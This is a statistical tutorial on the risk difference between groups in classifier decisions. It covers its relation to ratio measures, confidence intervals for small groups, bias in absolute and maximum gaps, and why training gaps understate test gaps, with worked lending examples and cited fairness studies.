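# Risk difference between groups on shifted data: how it is measured and why training and test gaps diverge

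## What does the risk difference between groups measure?

The risk difference (RD) is the gap between two groups in how often they receive a favourable decision. Banks, employers and public bodies use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or a benefit, and researchers use the RD to measure whether those outcomes differ between groups such as men and women. If a bank approves 50% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants, the RD is 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

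A developer can measure this gap while building a model, and can train the model under a limit on it. That measurement describes the training data, and the same model may show a much larger gap on other people. Any two samples differ by chance, training can fit a model too closely to the records in its sample, and the population may have changed since data collection. Separating these causes requires careful definitions, because several different gaps have similar names.

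### Several gaps on one table

A binary classifier is a rule that takes a person's recorded features, such as income and credit history, and returns one of two decisions. The positive decision is the favourable one. A group attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, sorts people into groups. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B, and we know who would repay.

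| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Group B | 24 | 16 | 6 | 54 |

The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who get the positive decision. The lender approves 45 + 5 = 50 people in group A and 24 + 6 = 30 in group B, so the selection rates are 0.50 and 0.30. Writing Ŷ = 1 for a positive decision,

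RD = P(Ŷ = 1 | A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | B) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20.

With the groups in the other order the signed RD is −0.20. The absolute RD drops the sign and is 0.20 either way.

Papers differ on whether to keep the sign. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, subtract the disadvantaged group's rate from the favoured group's and keep the sign, so a negative value means the classifier has reversed the original advantage. Du and Wu (2021), in *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias*, take the absolute value and require it to stay below a threshold. A classifier trained with a limit or penalty of this kind is called a constrained classifier. The sign is useful for comparing datasets, because a gap that goes from +0.05 to −0.05 has moved by ten percentage points while the absolute RD stays the same.

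The same subtraction can be applied to recorded outcomes or to a classifier's decisions, and the results can differ widely. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) discusses census records in which about 30% of the men and 11% of the women had a high income, a gap of 0.19. When a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) was trained on these records, the gap in its predictions was about 0.34. With sex removed from the inputs, the gap was still 0.28, because other features carried much of the same information. From here on, RD means the gap in the classifier's decisions.

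The arithmetic above does not use the repayment columns, but other common measures do. The base rate, the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, is 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. The true positive rate is the selection rate among people who would repay, which is 45/50 = 0.90 in group A and 24/40 = 0.60 in group B. The false positive rate is the selection rate among those who would default, which is 5/50 = 0.10 in group A and 6/60 = 0.10 in group B. The equalized odds gap is the pair of differences in the true and false positive rates, here 0.30 and 0. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) follows the usual definition, in which a classifier satisfies equalized odds when both differences are zero, and equality of opportunity when the true positive rates match. The accuracy gap is the difference in the share of correct decisions,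 here 0.12, because the lender is right about 90 of 100 people in group A and 78 of 100 in group B.

Now suppose the lender keeps its classifier for group A but decides each group B application by a fair coin toss. If the tosses split evenly, the lender approves 20 of the 40 applicants who would repay and 30 of the 60 who would default.

| A minus B | Original classifier | Coin toss for group B |
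|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 0.20 | 0 |
| True positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0 | −0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.12 | 0.40 |

The RD is now zero, but creditworthy people in group B are worse off than before. Only half of them get a loan, compared with nine tenths of creditworthy people in group A.

A model can also satisfy equalized odds and still have a nonzero RD. A group's selection rate equals its base rate times its true positive rate, plus the remaining share of the group times its false positive rate. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10, equalized odds holds, but the selection rates are 0.50 in group A and 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.42 in group B, so the RD is 0.08. Even a lender that made no mistakes would have an RD of 0.10, the difference in base rates.

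Kamiran and Calders proved that, starting from a perfect classifier, each point of RD removed lowers accuracy by at least a fraction of a point equal to the smaller group's share of the data. In the example that share is one half, so reducing the remaining RD of 0.10 to zero lowers accuracy by five points, or ten wrong decisions among 200 applicants.

### Where the name comes from

The term "risk difference" comes from epidemiology, where a risk is the probability that an outcome occurs. The 2021 tutorial *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* illustrates it with a Taiwanese study of bladder cancer. The cancer appeared in 37 of 2,134 patients who had pouches in the bladder wall and in 58 of 8,528 patients who did not, which gives 0.0173 − 0.0068 = 0.0105, or roughly one extra case for every 95 patients with pouches. Medical authors also call this measure absolute risk increase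 or absolute risk reduction, depending on the direction, and sometimes attributable risk. The tutorial warns against using "attributable risk" in observational studies because it suggests that the exposure caused the difference. The same caution applies to classifiers, where a gap of 0.20 means one more approval for every five applicants in group A than in group B but does not show whether group membership caused the gap.

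Data-mining researchers began using the measure around 2009 to look for discrimination in records of past decisions. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, introduced a collection of such measures and tried them on German credit data. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer used the difference to judge classifiers in 2010 and called it the discrimination score. Kamishima and colleagues call it the Calders-Verwer score. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, lists it as the mean difference, gives *slift_d* as another name, and reports that it was the most popular measure in early work on non-discriminatory learning. Recent papers mostly use the name "demographic parity difference". Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the condition that the selection rates are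 equal.

*A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) defines RD as the rate at which an institution denies a benefit to the protected group minus the rate at which it denies it to everyone else. This is closer to the medical sense of risk as something bad. On the lender's table, RD is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, the same as before, because each group's denial rate is one minus its approval rate. The paper also uses "selection rate" for a ratio between the groups, whereas in this report it always means the share of one group that is selected.

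The word "risk" is the most likely source of confusion. In the RD it means the rate of positive decisions, even when those decisions are welcome. In machine learning theory it usually means expected loss, the average penalty for a classifier's mistakes, and Asiaee and Aryan use it in that sense. A "risk disparity" may then be a difference in error between groups. If every mistake counts equally, this difference is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed. For the lender, the difference in error is −0.12, while the RD is 0.20.

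### Difference or ratio

The risk difference is 0.01 for selection rates of 0.02 and 0.01, and also for rates of 0.52 and 0.51. In the first case one group is twice as likely to be selected, while in the second it is about 2% more likely. The ratio of the rates therefore shows a serious disparity in the first case and almost none in the second.

At the 2024 FAccT conference, a main venue for research on algorithmic fairness, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two are related. Write d for the absolute difference between two rates and r for one minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, so that zero means equality on both scales. Then

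r = d / (the larger of the two rates).

Since no rate exceeds 1, r is never smaller than d. A cap on r therefore also limits d, but when the rates are low, r can take almost any value under a cap on d. For example, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 give d = 0.01 and r = 0.50.

In practice, people set different limits on the difference and the ratio, so a classifier can pass either test and fail the other. Žliobaitė describes a rule of thumb from US courts, which treat decisions as discriminatory when the protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the general group's. Rates of 0.80 for the general group and 0.70 for the protected group pass that test with a ratio of 0.875, but their difference of 0.10 exceeds a limit of 0.05. Rates of 0.02 and 0.01 are within that limit but fail the 80% test because their ratio is 0.5.

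How much the choice matters depends on where the rates lie. By another of the paper's theorems, if both rates are known to fall between 0.4 and 0.7, a difference of 0.05 means r is between 0.07 and 0.11. If they may fall anywhere from 0.01 to 0.41, r can be as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.83. Yeh and colleagues also randomly drew 1.5 million logistic regression models (a standard kind of classifier) and measured them on two datasets, one of criminal records and one of political statements. When the inputs left out the group attribute and its proxies, the differences in false positive and false negative rates stayed within a narrow range, but r still ranged from 0 to 1. A classifier may thus easily have a small difference even if nobody has tried to make it fair. The experiments covered error rates and accuracy, not selection rates, but the algebra holds for any rate between 0 and 1.

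They conclude that researchers should prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to, and should report both when they use the difference. They also asked five teams that had published earlier FAccT papers why they had chosen the difference, and all five said that previous work had used it.

A weakness of the ratio, though, is that its value depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. The lender's selection rates give 0.30/0.50 = 0.60, and its refusal rates give 0.50/0.70 = 0.71. The gap is wider for selection rates of 0.02 and 0.01, where the approval ratio is 0.01/0.02 = 0.50 and the refusal ratio is 0.98/0.99 = 0.99. The difference between those two groups is 0.01 for both approvals and refusals.

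The choice of measure can change which subgroups an investigation finds. Pedreschi and colleagues (2012) searched 1,000 German credit records for subgroups in which a protected group did badly, and ranked the subgroups by each measure. Every measure shows the same group behind, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The 1,000 subgroups with the largest RD left out one in which the protected group's refusal rate was more than six times that of other applicants, and included one in which it was only 1.4 times as high. The lists ranked by the ratio of refusals and by the ratio of approvals overlapped least.

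The legal measure varies by jurisdiction. Pedreschi and colleagues associate the RD with UK law, the ratio of refusals with the EU Court of Justice and the ratio of approvals with US courts. Žliobaitė, however, reads the UK's Sex Discrimination Act as a ratio test, so anyone who needs the legal standard would need to check the statute.

Medical researchers have debated the same choice for longer, but they tend to make the opposite mistake of reporting only the relative effect. A treatment that lowers a risk from 0.80 to 0.64 and one that lowers it from 0.05 to 0.04 both achieve a 20% relative reduction, but the benefit to patients is 16 percentage points in the first case and 1 in the second. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for reports of randomised trials, recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects for binary outcomes. A related guideline, *Reporting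 of cluster randomised crossover trials*, explains why both are needed. Relative effects tend to be more stable across populations with different baseline risks, but on their own they can exaggerate an effect when the outcome is rare. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, published in January 2026, past reviews found both kinds of effect in only 8% to 20% of trial reports, and absolute effects were reported much less often than relative ones.

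For a classifier, the simplest remedy is to report the two selection rates next to the RD so readers can compute any of these ratios.

### Zero gaps and unjust gaps

A classifier has an RD of zero if it approves everyone, refuses everyone or decides by coin toss. Žliobaitė considers this correct for a measure of discrimination, because a constant prediction treats all people equally. The RD therefore does not measure whether a classifier is useful, which is one reason to report accuracy beside it. A low approval rate also limits how large the RD can be. With groups of equal size and an overall approval rate of 2%, the RD cannot exceed 0.04, even if every approval goes to one group. Žliobaitė's survey includes a normalised difference, which divides the RD by the largest value possible at the given approval rate. For the lender, which approves 40% of all applicants, that maximum is 0.80 and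 the normalised difference is 0.25.

Leaving true outcomes out of the formula can be an advantage when the recorded outcomes are biased. Kamiran and Calders imagine an employment bureau that records a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, in a market where companies have long favoured white men for senior posts. An accuracy gap or equalized odds gap computed from those records treats past hiring decisions as correct, so a classifier that copied the old bias perfectly would show no gap on either measure, while the RD would reveal the bias. Where the records are sound, as they might be for loan repayment, this argument is much weaker and the coin-toss example matters more.

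Even when people agree about the records, some treat any difference in selection rates as suspect, while others hold that part of it may have a legitimate explanation and that only the remainder counts. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university where one programme admits 20% of applicants of either sex and another admits 60%. If 80 of the women and 20 of the men choose the harder programme, the university admits 28 women and 52 men, an RD of 0.24. The survey describes a measure called the unexplained difference, which subtracts from the RD the part that follows from the groups' different choices. That part is calculated by multiplying each programme's admission rate by the share of men who applied there minus the share of women, then adding the results: 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.24. This equals the whole RD, so the unexplained difference is zero.

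The calculation is the same with neighbourhoods in place of programmes. Banks once refused loans to residents of selected districts, a practice known as redlining, and the refusals fell mainly on non-white people because many more of them lived there. Adjusting for neighbourhood would explain away that gap too. The dispute is therefore over which explanations are legitimate, and no formula applied to the table can settle it. An RD of 0.20 is a reason to ask how the gap arose, but it does not by itself establish injustice, which can exist even when the RD is zero.

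### Source, target and shift

All the tables so far describe one set of people. The source distribution is the population the training data come from, and the target distribution is the population on which the classifier is tested or used. The training gap is the RD on the data used to fit or tune the classifier. The test gap is the RD on data not used for fitting, which may come from the source or from a shifted target. Each gap has a margin of error because the counts in any table are a sample.

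Source and target can differ even when nothing changes over time. Du and Wu study classifiers that are trained on an unrepresentative sample and then applied to a more general population. In other cases, the difference arises over time. Asiaee and Aryan open with the example of a hospital that trains a model on patients from 2019 and still uses it in 2023.

Four kinds of shift will matter:

- Under covariate shift, the features change in distribution while the chance of each outcome, given the features and the group, stays the same.
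- Under label shift within groups, which Asiaee and Aryan call group-conditional prior probability shift, base rates change within groups while the features of people with a given outcome and group stay the same.
- Under concept shift, the chance of an outcome given the features changes, so that an income which used to predict repayment no longer does.
- Under group-share shift, or demographic shift, only the relative sizes of the groups change.

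Real populations can shift in more than one way at once. Asiaee and Aryan's definition allows group sizes and the base rates within groups to change at the same time.

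## How is the gap estimated from a sample, and how certain is the estimate?

Anyone who wants to blame a shift for a wider gap first needs to know how far the gap would move by chance.

The usual estimator puts sample shares in place of the population's selection rates. Let n1 and n0 be the numbers of people in the two groups, and p1 and p0 the shares of them that the classifier selects. The estimated RD is p1 − p0, and its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true RD, is

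SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p0(1 − p0)/n0 ).

Each fraction is the variance of one group's rate, and the variances add because the groups contain different people. In large samples the estimate is close to normally distributed around the true RD, so the Wald interval, which runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, contains the true RD in about 95% of samples.

| Group sizes | Selection rates | RD | Standard error | 95% interval |
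|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,900 and 3,300 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.086 to 0.114 |
| 100 and 50 | 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.058 | −0.014 to 0.214 |

The estimate is the same in both rows, but the margin is about ±0.014 in the first and ±0.11 in the second. The smaller sample is compatible with no gap and with a gap twice as large as the estimate. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and they have to come from both groups. Even with an unlimited number of people in the larger group, the 50 people in the smaller group would leave a margin of ±0.08.

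The ratio of selection rates also has a confidence interval. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) derived the ratio's large-sample distribution in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*. In the table the ratio is 0.50 in both rows. A standard calculation on the logarithmic scale gives an interval of 0.45 to 0.56 for the larger sample and 0.20 to 1.25 for the smaller one. The second interval includes 0.80, so it is too wide to show whether the classifier passes the 80% rule.

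The formula holds for independent records. If a medical test set contains several images of each patient, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The classifier must also be fixed before the sample is drawn, so the formula does not cover the training gap, which is measured on the same records used to fit the classifier.

### When the usual interval fails

The Wald interval is least reliable in small groups with selection rates near 0 or 1. If a classifier selects nobody in a group, p(1 − p) is zero, so the formula gives that group's rate no uncertainty, even if the group has only two members.

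Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) show this in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, using the Adult dataset of US census records, where a classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compare each subgroup with everyone else.

| Subgroup | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female, under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
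| Male, over 65, Asian or Pacific Islander | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| Female, over 65, white | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

In the first row, the Wald interval is only about one percentage point wide, even though the group has just two people. In the second row, the interval's lower end of −0.271 is impossible. The classifier selects about 20% of everyone else, so a gap that large would require a negative selection rate among the 12 men. With 210 people, the three methods agree to within about one percentage point.

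The bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling instead of using the formula. An analyst draws many new samples of the same size from the test records, with replacement, recalculates the RD in each, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This works for almost any measure, but it doesn't solve the problem of a sample that is too small. If a group has only two people and neither was selected, its selection rate is also zero in every resample, so the bootstrap gives the same interval as the Wald method in the first row.

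A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution over the possible rates before the data are considered. Ferrara and colleagues sort people into four cells by whether they were selected or refused and whether they belong to the subgroup. Their default prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary person to each cell. They then update the prior with the data, draw many sets of rates from the resulting distribution, calculate the RD for each set, and again take the middle 95%. If a group has two people and neither was selected, the added people change the count to one selected out of four, and the interval becomes suitably wide.

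The drawback is that the prior matters most where data are scarcest. This prior gives the two-person group an estimated selection rate of one in four, or 25%, slightly above everyone else's, although the classifier selected neither member. When Ferrara and colleagues used priors based on the training data, the upper end of the interval fell from 0.488 to between 0.000 and 0.037, depending on the strength of the prior. Readers therefore need to know which prior was used to calculate an interval.

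A method that the statistician Robert Newcombe published in 1998 avoids both the prior and the resampling. It starts from a Wilson interval for each group, which contains every rate p for which the observed share is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. Because this uses the variance at p, and not at the observed share, the interval keeps a sensible width when the observed share is zero. If the Wilson intervals run from l1 to u1 and from l0 to u0, the interval for the RD runs

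from (p1 − p0) − √( (p1 − l1)² + (u0 − p0)² ) to (p1 − p0) + √( (u1 − p1)² + (p0 − l0)² ).

For the groups of 100 and 50 this gives −0.032 to 0.205, slightly lower at both ends than the Wald interval. For the two-person subgroup it gives roughly −0.20 to 0.46, close to the Bayesian result with a flat prior.

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox that checks medical imaging models for differences between patient groups, makes similar choices. It uses Wilson intervals for measures that are proportions, such as accuracy and sensitivity, and offers a percentile bootstrap for every measure. A selection rate is also a proportion, so the Wilson interval suits it too. The toolbox includes a method of Newcombe's for the area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a model ranks cases), not for a difference between two rates.

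Some researchers prefer bounds that hold at any sample size. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, used Bernstein's inequality to build intervals for group disparities in small annotated samples. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the simpler Hoeffding inequality. With at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) people in the sample, the estimated rate is within ε of the true one with probability 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore requires 738 people in one group. The normal approximation requires about 246 when the rate is 0.20, so the stronger guarantee needs a sample three times as large.

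### How small a group can show a gap?

In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Antonio Ferrara describes standard practice as calculating one number on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold. The threshold is the same for 10 people as for 10,000. Ferrara and colleagues propose reporting a violation when the 95% interval for the RD excludes zero. They use the Wald interval if each of the four cells holds at least 30 people and the Bayesian interval otherwise.

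They compared the new test with a threshold of 0.10 on four datasets, splitting each at random 20 times into two parts for training and one for testing. In one small subgroup of COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the estimated gap crossed the threshold in about half of the splits, but the test never found a violation. In a large subgroup of Adult, the estimated gap stayed below the threshold, but the test found a violation because the interval excluded zero.

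The cut-off of 30 made little difference to the totals. Across all subgroups and splits of Adult, the procedure found 1,159 violations when it used the Wald interval for any group with at least one person in each cell, and 1,097 with the cut-off at 30. The extra 62 came from small cells, where the Wald interval is too narrow. The count barely changed for cut-offs from 10 to 1,000.

The same calculations give the smallest group in which the test can detect a disadvantage. If a classifier refuses half of the population, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals for the test to detect one. If it refuses 90%, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because the probability of 35 refusals in a row at that rate is 0.9³⁵, or about 0.025. An employer that interviews one applicant in ten could refuse all 30 members of a minority without triggering the test.

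A result of "no violation" in a small group is weak evidence about how the classifier treats that group. Very large groups have the opposite problem, because with enough data the interval will exclude zero even when the gap is only half a percentage point. Ferrara and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid arbitrary thresholds, but the 5% significance level is also a convention, and someone still has to decide how large a gap matters. The interval is more useful for that decision than the test result, since it shows whether the data rule out gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 as well as zero.

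### Why the absolute gap runs too high

Suppose a classifier selects 13% of both groups in the population, so the true RD is zero. In samples of 100 and 50 people the standard error is again about 0.058. The signed estimate falls above zero about as often as below, and over many samples it averages zero. Dropping the sign turns every negative estimate into a positive one. For a normal distribution the average then becomes √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors:

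0.8 × 0.058 = 0.046.

A classifier with no gap will therefore show an average absolute gap of almost five percentage points in samples of this size. With groups of 6,900 and 3,300, the average is 0.6 percentage points. If a developer measures the absolute gap on a large sample and then on a small one, the gap will usually seem to have grown, even though the classifier and the population are the same.

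The bias does not depend much on the normal approximation. A lemma in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* bounds the mean absolute error of an unbiased estimate by its standard deviation. When the true RD is zero, the estimated absolute gap equals the absolute error, so its average is at most one standard error, whatever the shape of the sampling distribution. The bias shrinks as the true gap grows, to about 0.17 standard errors when the true gap is one standard error and 0.02 when it is two.

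Besse and colleagues note that researchers often deal with sampling error by averaging over several samples. This helps if they average signed gaps, but averaging absolute gaps leaves the upward bias in place, however many samples they use.

An interval for the absolute gap should be derived from the interval for the signed gap, as in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024). If the signed interval excludes zero, the analyst takes the absolute values of its endpoints and puts the smaller one first. If it includes zero, the absolute interval runs from zero to the larger of the two absolute values. The small sample's signed interval of −0.014 to 0.214 becomes 0 to 0.214.

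### The largest of many gaps

The bias is worse when an evaluation covers many groups and reports the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates. Suppose every group has 100 people in the sample and a true selection rate of 0.20. Each group's rate then has a standard error of 0.04, and the expected difference between the highest and the lowest grows with the number of groups:

| Number of groups | Expected largest gap when every true gap is zero |
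|---|---|
| 2 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.149 |

With ten groups, a threshold of 0.10 would flag most classifiers that treat every group alike.

Real groups also differ in size, and the smallest often has the most extreme rate. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will complete their programmes. Their test set had 42,138 records, but only 42 belonged to students of "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. Before any adjustment, the model predicted success for 83.2% of women, 70.6% of men and 35.7% of the unknown-gender group.

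The gap between women and men is 0.126, with a margin of less than 0.01. The largest gap among the three groups is 0.475, and it depends on 15 positive predictions out of 42. McConvey and colleagues drew 5,000 bootstrap samples and found an interval of 0.21 to 0.50 for the group's positive rate. The Wald formula gives the same range, since 0.357 is far from both 0 and 1. By the same formula the gap with women lies between about 0.33 and 0.62. The evidence for a gap is strong even with 42 people, but its size is very uncertain. (A positive prediction here means that the college does not flag the student for support, so it is debatable whether the group with fewer of them is worse off.)

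Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no true gaps, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Sutariya and Petersen apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. They obtain the p-values by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the real one, with each difference divided by its standard error.

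The estimated gap also depends on the comparison group. Ferrara and colleagues compare women under 25 with everyone else. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox compares them only with men aged 25 or over, so that the two groups differ on every attribute. The two tools can therefore report different gaps for young women from identical predictions.

A correction for multiple tests limits false positives but does not shrink the largest estimated gap. The largest of 20 estimated gaps is likely to be smaller on new data, and the best remedy is to measure that group's gap again on people whose data were not used to select it.

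### Has the gap changed?

To test whether a gap differs between two separate test sets, such as one from the source and one from the target, an analyst divides the difference between the signed gaps by its standard error:

z = (RD_target − RD_source) / √( SE_target² + SE_source² ).

A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the source sample has 6,900 and 3,300 people and an RD of 0.10, as before, and in the target sample the classifier selects 30% of the 100 people in one group and 10% of the 50 in the other. The gap has doubled to 0.20, but its standard error in the target is 0.062 and z is 1.6, so the change is not significant. With the same rates and target groups of 1,000 and 500 people, z would be 4.8.

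Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the estimates differ. When the standard errors are equal, a difference of 2.8 standard errors is significant, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9. Absolute gaps are also unsuitable because they hide a reversal of sign.

When two models make decisions about the same people, for example before and after a developer adds a limit on the gap, Sutariya and Petersen point out that the samples are paired and need different statistics. Most people get the same decision from both models and add no noise to the comparison. For each person, let d be 1 if the new model turns a refusal into an approval, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes. The change in RD is the average d in group A minus the average d in group B. Its standard error is √(v1/n1 + v0/n0), where v is the variance of d within a group. This variance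 equals the share of people in the group whose decision changed minus the square of the group's average d.

In a sample of 1,000 people from each group, the old model has selection rates of 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B. In group A, the new model approves 30 people the old one refused and refuses 10 the old one approved. In group B, it newly approves 5 and newly refuses 15. The RD therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The paired standard error of this change is 0.0077, so z is 3.9, which is strong evidence of a change on this population. Treating the two models' decisions as independent would give a standard error of 0.022 and a z of 1.3, and the analyst would miss the change.

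This formula is also unreliable for small groups. One adjustment that McConvey and colleagues tried, called Reject Option, changes uncertain predictions in favour of the smallest group. It raised the number of positive predictions among the 42 students from 19 to 23. The paired formula for this rate gives z = 2.1, which appears significant, but an exact test gives a p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, based on the probability that four changes would all go the same way if each were a coin toss.

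### One model or many

A standard error from one test set estimates how much the measured RD would vary across samples of people if the classifier stayed the same. It does not include the variation from retraining. A developer who collects new training data and fits the model again gets a different classifier, which may have a different RD in the same population.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, ran two experiments that help separate the sources of variation in the gap. They used eight datasets, including census, credit and health insurance records. In the first experiment, they drew 1,000 records, trained a classifier on them and calculated its gaps. They repeated this 10,000 times, so the results reflect changes in the model as well as measurement error. In the second, they isolated measurement error by training a single classifier and measuring its gaps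 on 10,000 different samples of 1,000 records. They used these experiments to motivate a method that certifies the worst gap over a range of nearby populations.

The gaps varied widely in both, and Ehyaei and colleagues single out HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity credit, as especially unstable. The standard error accounts for much of this variation. Their settings specify balanced samples, so each group has 500 people. If a fixed classifier selects about half of each group, the standard error is 0.032 and the 95% margin is ±0.06. The full range over 10,000 trials would be about twice as wide, at ±0.12, because the most extreme of that many results typically lies nearly four standard errors from the average. Wide bands in this kind of plot are therefore not evidence that the model itself is unstable.

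Ehyaei and colleagues plot the results as bands, and the widths of two bands cannot simply be subtracted to find the effect of retraining. Variances can, provided that each retrained model is tested on new people and the test samples are equally large:

variance across retrained models = variance of their true gaps + average measurement variance.

For example, if measured gaps had a standard deviation of 0.05 with retraining and 0.03 without, the true gaps would vary between models with a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.04. A larger test set would reduce the 0.03 but not the 0.04. More training data would often reduce the 0.04, so results from models trained on 1,000 records may overstate how much the gap varies between models trained on many more.

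The right standard error depends on what is being evaluated. A college that has bought one model and will use it unchanged needs only the measurement error, so McConvey and colleagues kept every model fixed in their bootstrap. A bank that refits its model every month, or a researcher who claims that a training method reduces the gap, also needs to measure the variation between models by training several times on different samples.

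Changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made in training, captures a small part of that variation. McConvey and colleagues reran one adjustment with 20 seeds, and the positive rate of the 42 students was 0.452 every time, but the bootstrap interval for that rate ran from 0.31 to 0.60.

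## Why can the training gap be too small when nothing in the population has changed?

The standard error does not apply to the training gap, because the developer used the same records to build the classifier and often tried to make the gap on them small. The training gap can therefore be much smaller than the gap on new people from the same population. Every test gap in this section is measured on data from the source distribution, so none of the differences between training and test gaps are due to a shift.

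### A gap of zero by construction

Suppose a lender already has a score for each applicant, built on other data, and approves everyone above a threshold. To equalise the selection rates, it sets a separate threshold for each group so that the same share of each training sample passes, which makes the training gap exactly zero. The sample has 100 people in group A and 50 in group B, and about 13% of each group passes.

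Tuning the thresholds removes the sampling error from the measured gap but leaves it in the classifier, so the share of the population above each threshold will differ somewhat from 13%. If the sample from group A happened to contain unusually strong applicants, the threshold is too high and fewer new applicants will pass. This error is typically close in size to the ordinary standard error of a selection rate, and the errors in the two groups are independent. The true RD therefore varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.058, the standard error calculated earlier for groups of this size.

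A test sample of the same size adds its own error of 0.058. The variances add, so the test gap has a standard deviation of √(0.058² + 0.058²) = 0.082, and its average absolute value is 0.8 × 0.082 = 0.065.

| | Average absolute training gap | Average absolute true gap | Average absolute test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fixed in advance, true RD of zero | 0.046 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Thresholds tuned to a training gap of zero | 0 | 0.046 | 0.065 |

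With tuned thresholds, the absolute test gap exceeds 0.10 about 22% of the time. A larger test sample would reduce the average absolute test gap only to 0.046, which is the average size of the true gap. Reducing it further takes more training data. With 6,900 people from one group and 3,300 from the other in the training sample, the true gap would average 0.006.

A developer can also aim for a smaller gap than the limit allows. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) studies classifiers that must keep the absolute RD below a chosen limit. It warns that a classifier fitted to a finite sample may slightly exceed that limit in the population, so its guarantee allows a margin above the limit that shrinks as the sample grows. Its method adds offsets when estimating the thresholds. Larger offsets make a violation less likely, but the classifier needs more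 data to approach the best accuracy that the limit allows.

### Models that memorise exceptions

Errors in the thresholds are about equally likely to favour either group, but more flexible models can err in a consistent direction. Suppose an unconstrained classifier approves 20 of 100 people in group A and 5 of 50 in group B, an RD of 0.10. Approving five more people in group B brings the training gap to zero. A simple model can do this only by changing its rule for everyone who resembles those five, so similar new applicants benefit too. A model with enough parameters can memorise the five as isolated exceptions. New applicants are then approved at the old rates, and the test gap returns to about 0.10 with group A ahead.

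In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy that uses one half of the training data to fit the model and the other half to decide how heavily to penalise violations of the limit. They compared this with using all the training data for both purposes. They chose neural networks more complex than the Adult and COMPAS datasets needed, so that overfitting would be visible, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

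| Test results | No limit | Same data for both | Separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, worst violation | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| Adult, error rate | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS, worst violation | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| COMPAS, error rate | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.378 |

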